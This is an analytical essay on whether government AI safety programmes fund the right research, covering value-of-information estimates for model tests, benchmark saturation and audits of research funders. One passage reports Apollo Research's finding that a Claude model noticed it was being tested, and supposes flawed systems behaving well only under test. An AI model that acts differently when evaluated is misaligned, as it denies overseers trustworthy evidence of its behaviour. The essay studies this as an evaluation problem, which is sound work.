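The bodies that test frontier models work on most of the subjects ranked highest in the survey. AI Forge matches the ranking less closely, since its interpretability and robustness challenges cover subjects from both halves. Agencies don't publish their spending in these categories, so the table can show only that somebody is working on a subject, not whether it gets the right amount of funding.

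A mismatch may also reflect a different goal. The survey's questions were about preventing severe harm. In March 2026, NIST told its outside advisory committee that CAISI had five focus areas. Two were about promoting AI adoption at home and abroad, and a third was tracking competition with China. The other two, secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries, are closer to what the experts were rating. A study of a Chinese model's abilities could be an excellent way to track competition but a mediocre way to prevent disasters. Some work serves both purposes. For example, CAISI's draft guidance on uplift fits the Singapore participants' call for studies of how much AI would help an attacker.

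The clearest gaps concern what happens after a model is released. The Singapore participants want trials of chatbots' effects on mental health, with cautious, gradual release as in trials of new medicines. AISI studies emotional dependence on chatbots, but AI Forge has no challenge on the subject. None of AI Forge's five robustness challenges from June was specifically about safeguards that survive when someone downloads and retrains a model. Most of the government programmes pay for tests of models, while the third gap in the safety report is about harm to people who use models.

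### What a better test is worth

Another way to judge research is to ask which decision it would improve, and by how much. Economists call this the value of information.

Suppose an official has to decide whether to allow the use of a new AI system. A sound system would bring benefits of $8 million, a flawed one would cause losses of $100 million, and 10% of systems are flawed. Without a test, allowing the system is worth, on average:

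0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8, or a loss of $2.8 million.

The official does better to refuse it and get 0. Now suppose there is a test that catches 80% of flawed systems and passes 90% of sound ones. If the official allows only systems that pass, then 81% of all systems are sound and allowed, and 2% are flawed and allowed. Each decision is worth:

0.81 × 8 − 0.02 × 100 = 4.48, or $4.48 million.

If researchers improve the test so that it catches 95% of flawed systems, flawed systems that are allowed make up only 0.5% of all systems, and each decision is worth $5.98 million. The research is therefore worth $1.5 million per decision. A second project might raise the share of sound systems that pass from 90% to 95%. That would add $0.36 million per decision, so the first project is about four times as valuable.

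All of this assumes that the official acts on the result. If a minister has already promised to allow the system, a better test is worth nothing for this decision. If officials follow the test half the time and otherwise do what they had planned, the improvement is worth $0.75 million.

Some AI tests affect real decisions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Many developers have also publicly committed to particular precautions if a model passes a certain threshold. Research that makes such a test more accurate has an obvious use. CAISI's work with the General Services Administration does too. The GSA runs a platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI, and NIST says that CAISI will help these agencies evaluate systems in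 their day-to-day work.

The result of this calculation depends on several guesses. If 2% of systems are flawed instead of 10%, the better test is worth $0.3 million per decision, and if 20% are flawed, it is worth $3 million. Few officials could say with confidence which figure is closer to the truth. Someone also has to estimate the losses in dollars, which is partly a political judgement.

The method also undervalues research whose use nobody can yet foresee. A theory of how models acquire new abilities might improve a hundred decisions in ten years, but an analyst who has to name those decisions today would value it at zero. The method therefore works much better for choosing between two ways to improve a test than for choosing between test development and basic science.

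### How quickly a test goes out of date

The value of research also depends on how long its results stay useful. If officials make 20 decisions a year, the better test is worth $30 million a year, but only while it keeps working.

Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers introduce new benchmarks, and developers then improve on them, game them and saturate them, meaning the best models all score near the top. We have no good general estimate of how long this takes, but the growth in models' abilities gives a rough idea. At the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If that task length triples every year, a new test whose hardest tasks take people four and a half hours will last about two years. A team that needs 18 months to build the test will leave officials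 six months to use it. Growth has been faster on some of AISI's cyber tests. If task length doubles every four months, models will be able to do the hardest tasks after about 13 months, before the team has finished building the test.

A test that has become too easy for the best models can still be useful for others. Downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the best models on common benchmarks, according to the 2026 Singapore participants, so officials could keep using the test on those models for a while.

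A worse problem arises when a test stops working without anyone noticing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often wrote that it was being tested, and concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions. Suppose flawed systems learn to behave well under test, and the share of them that the official's test catches falls from 80% to 30%. Each decision then loses $0.52 million on average (0.81 × 8 − 0.07 × 100). The official would do better to refuse every system, but will keep trusting the test unless somebody checks it. Part of any budget for new tests should therefore go to checking existing ones.

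Lists of priorities also become outdated. O'Brien and colleagues noted that new problems appeared soon after their survey closed, as developers released models that reason at length before answering. AI Forge therefore revises its challenges every six months, but frequent revision helps only if someone also checks whether the previous list was good.

### What auditors have examined

Auditors could examine whether the right research was funded, but the published audits closest to these programmes mostly cover other subjects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers how federal agencies buy AI and recommends that they collect and apply lessons from past purchases. The Commerce Department's inspector general audited NIST's National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, and found a growing backlog and no sustainable way of managing it (Smith, *Commerce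 OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management*, 2026). This is a useful warning for AI measurement, since a funder that pays for a shared set of tests also has to pay people to maintain it. The inspector general's summary of the department's main challenges for 2026 mentions NIST's dilapidated buildings and discusses AI mainly as something the department uses (Commerce OIG).

GAO's 2018 review of how NIST finds out which measurements industry needs was more relevant to this question, but it was published five years before the US government had an AI safety institute.

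The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, has examined UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research. According to Computer Weekly, the NAO found that government departments tell UKRI their priorities through meetings, strategies, budgets and other channels, but that nobody combines or ranks those priorities. The NAO's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) adds that UKRI needs to deal with over-optimism in the early stages of projects. Neither finding is about AISI's own choices, though two of UKRI's member bodies assessed the applications for AISI's Systemic Safety Grants.

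Legislators have asked about the institutes more directly. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked the British government how adequate its modelling of frontier AI risks was. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied by describing AISI's purpose and the experts and companies it works with (Westminster Brief). At a hearing in the US House of Representatives in January, the White House science policy director, Michael Kratsios, said that CAISI would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte said it needed close to $100 million a year, about ten times its 2026 limit, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Neither exchange settled whether the institutes chose the right problems. A bill on the Senate Commerce Committee's website has a section on CAISI and another headed "Progress report", which could be a place to answer that question.

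### How an audit of priorities could work

Gareth Davies, the head of the NAO, told The Independent that new ideas "will not have a track record of delivery". An auditor therefore shouldn't condemn a funder for one risky project that failed.

An auditor can judge a whole set of projects more fairly than a single project. Suppose a funder records its estimate of each project's chance of success before it pays, and supports 40 projects with a 25% chance each. About 10 should succeed, though chance alone could easily make that 7 or 13. If only 3 succeed, the estimates were probably too optimistic, and the funder should have chosen differently or asked for better evidence. Recording the estimates would cost almost nothing, but the funder has to do it before the results come in.

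Rejected proposals are also useful evidence. AISI's Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. Suppose AISI contacts all 101 teams in two years and finds that 45 of the 60 funded teams have done the work they proposed, along with 20 of the other 41. Those rates are 75% and 49%, so the grants seem to have raised the chance of a team doing the work by about 26 percentage points. The true effect is probably smaller, because reviewers chose the stronger teams. Comparing only the proposals just above and just below the cut-off would reduce this bias, but the sample would be small.

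An auditor could then ask independent experts to judge the finished work without telling them which teams had received grants. If the rejected teams' results were just as useful, the reviewers' choices added little, and the funder could save money with a simpler selection process. This would test only the choice among the proposals that AISI received. For problems that AISI never invited anyone to work on, an auditor would still need the experts' lists and some rough arithmetic.
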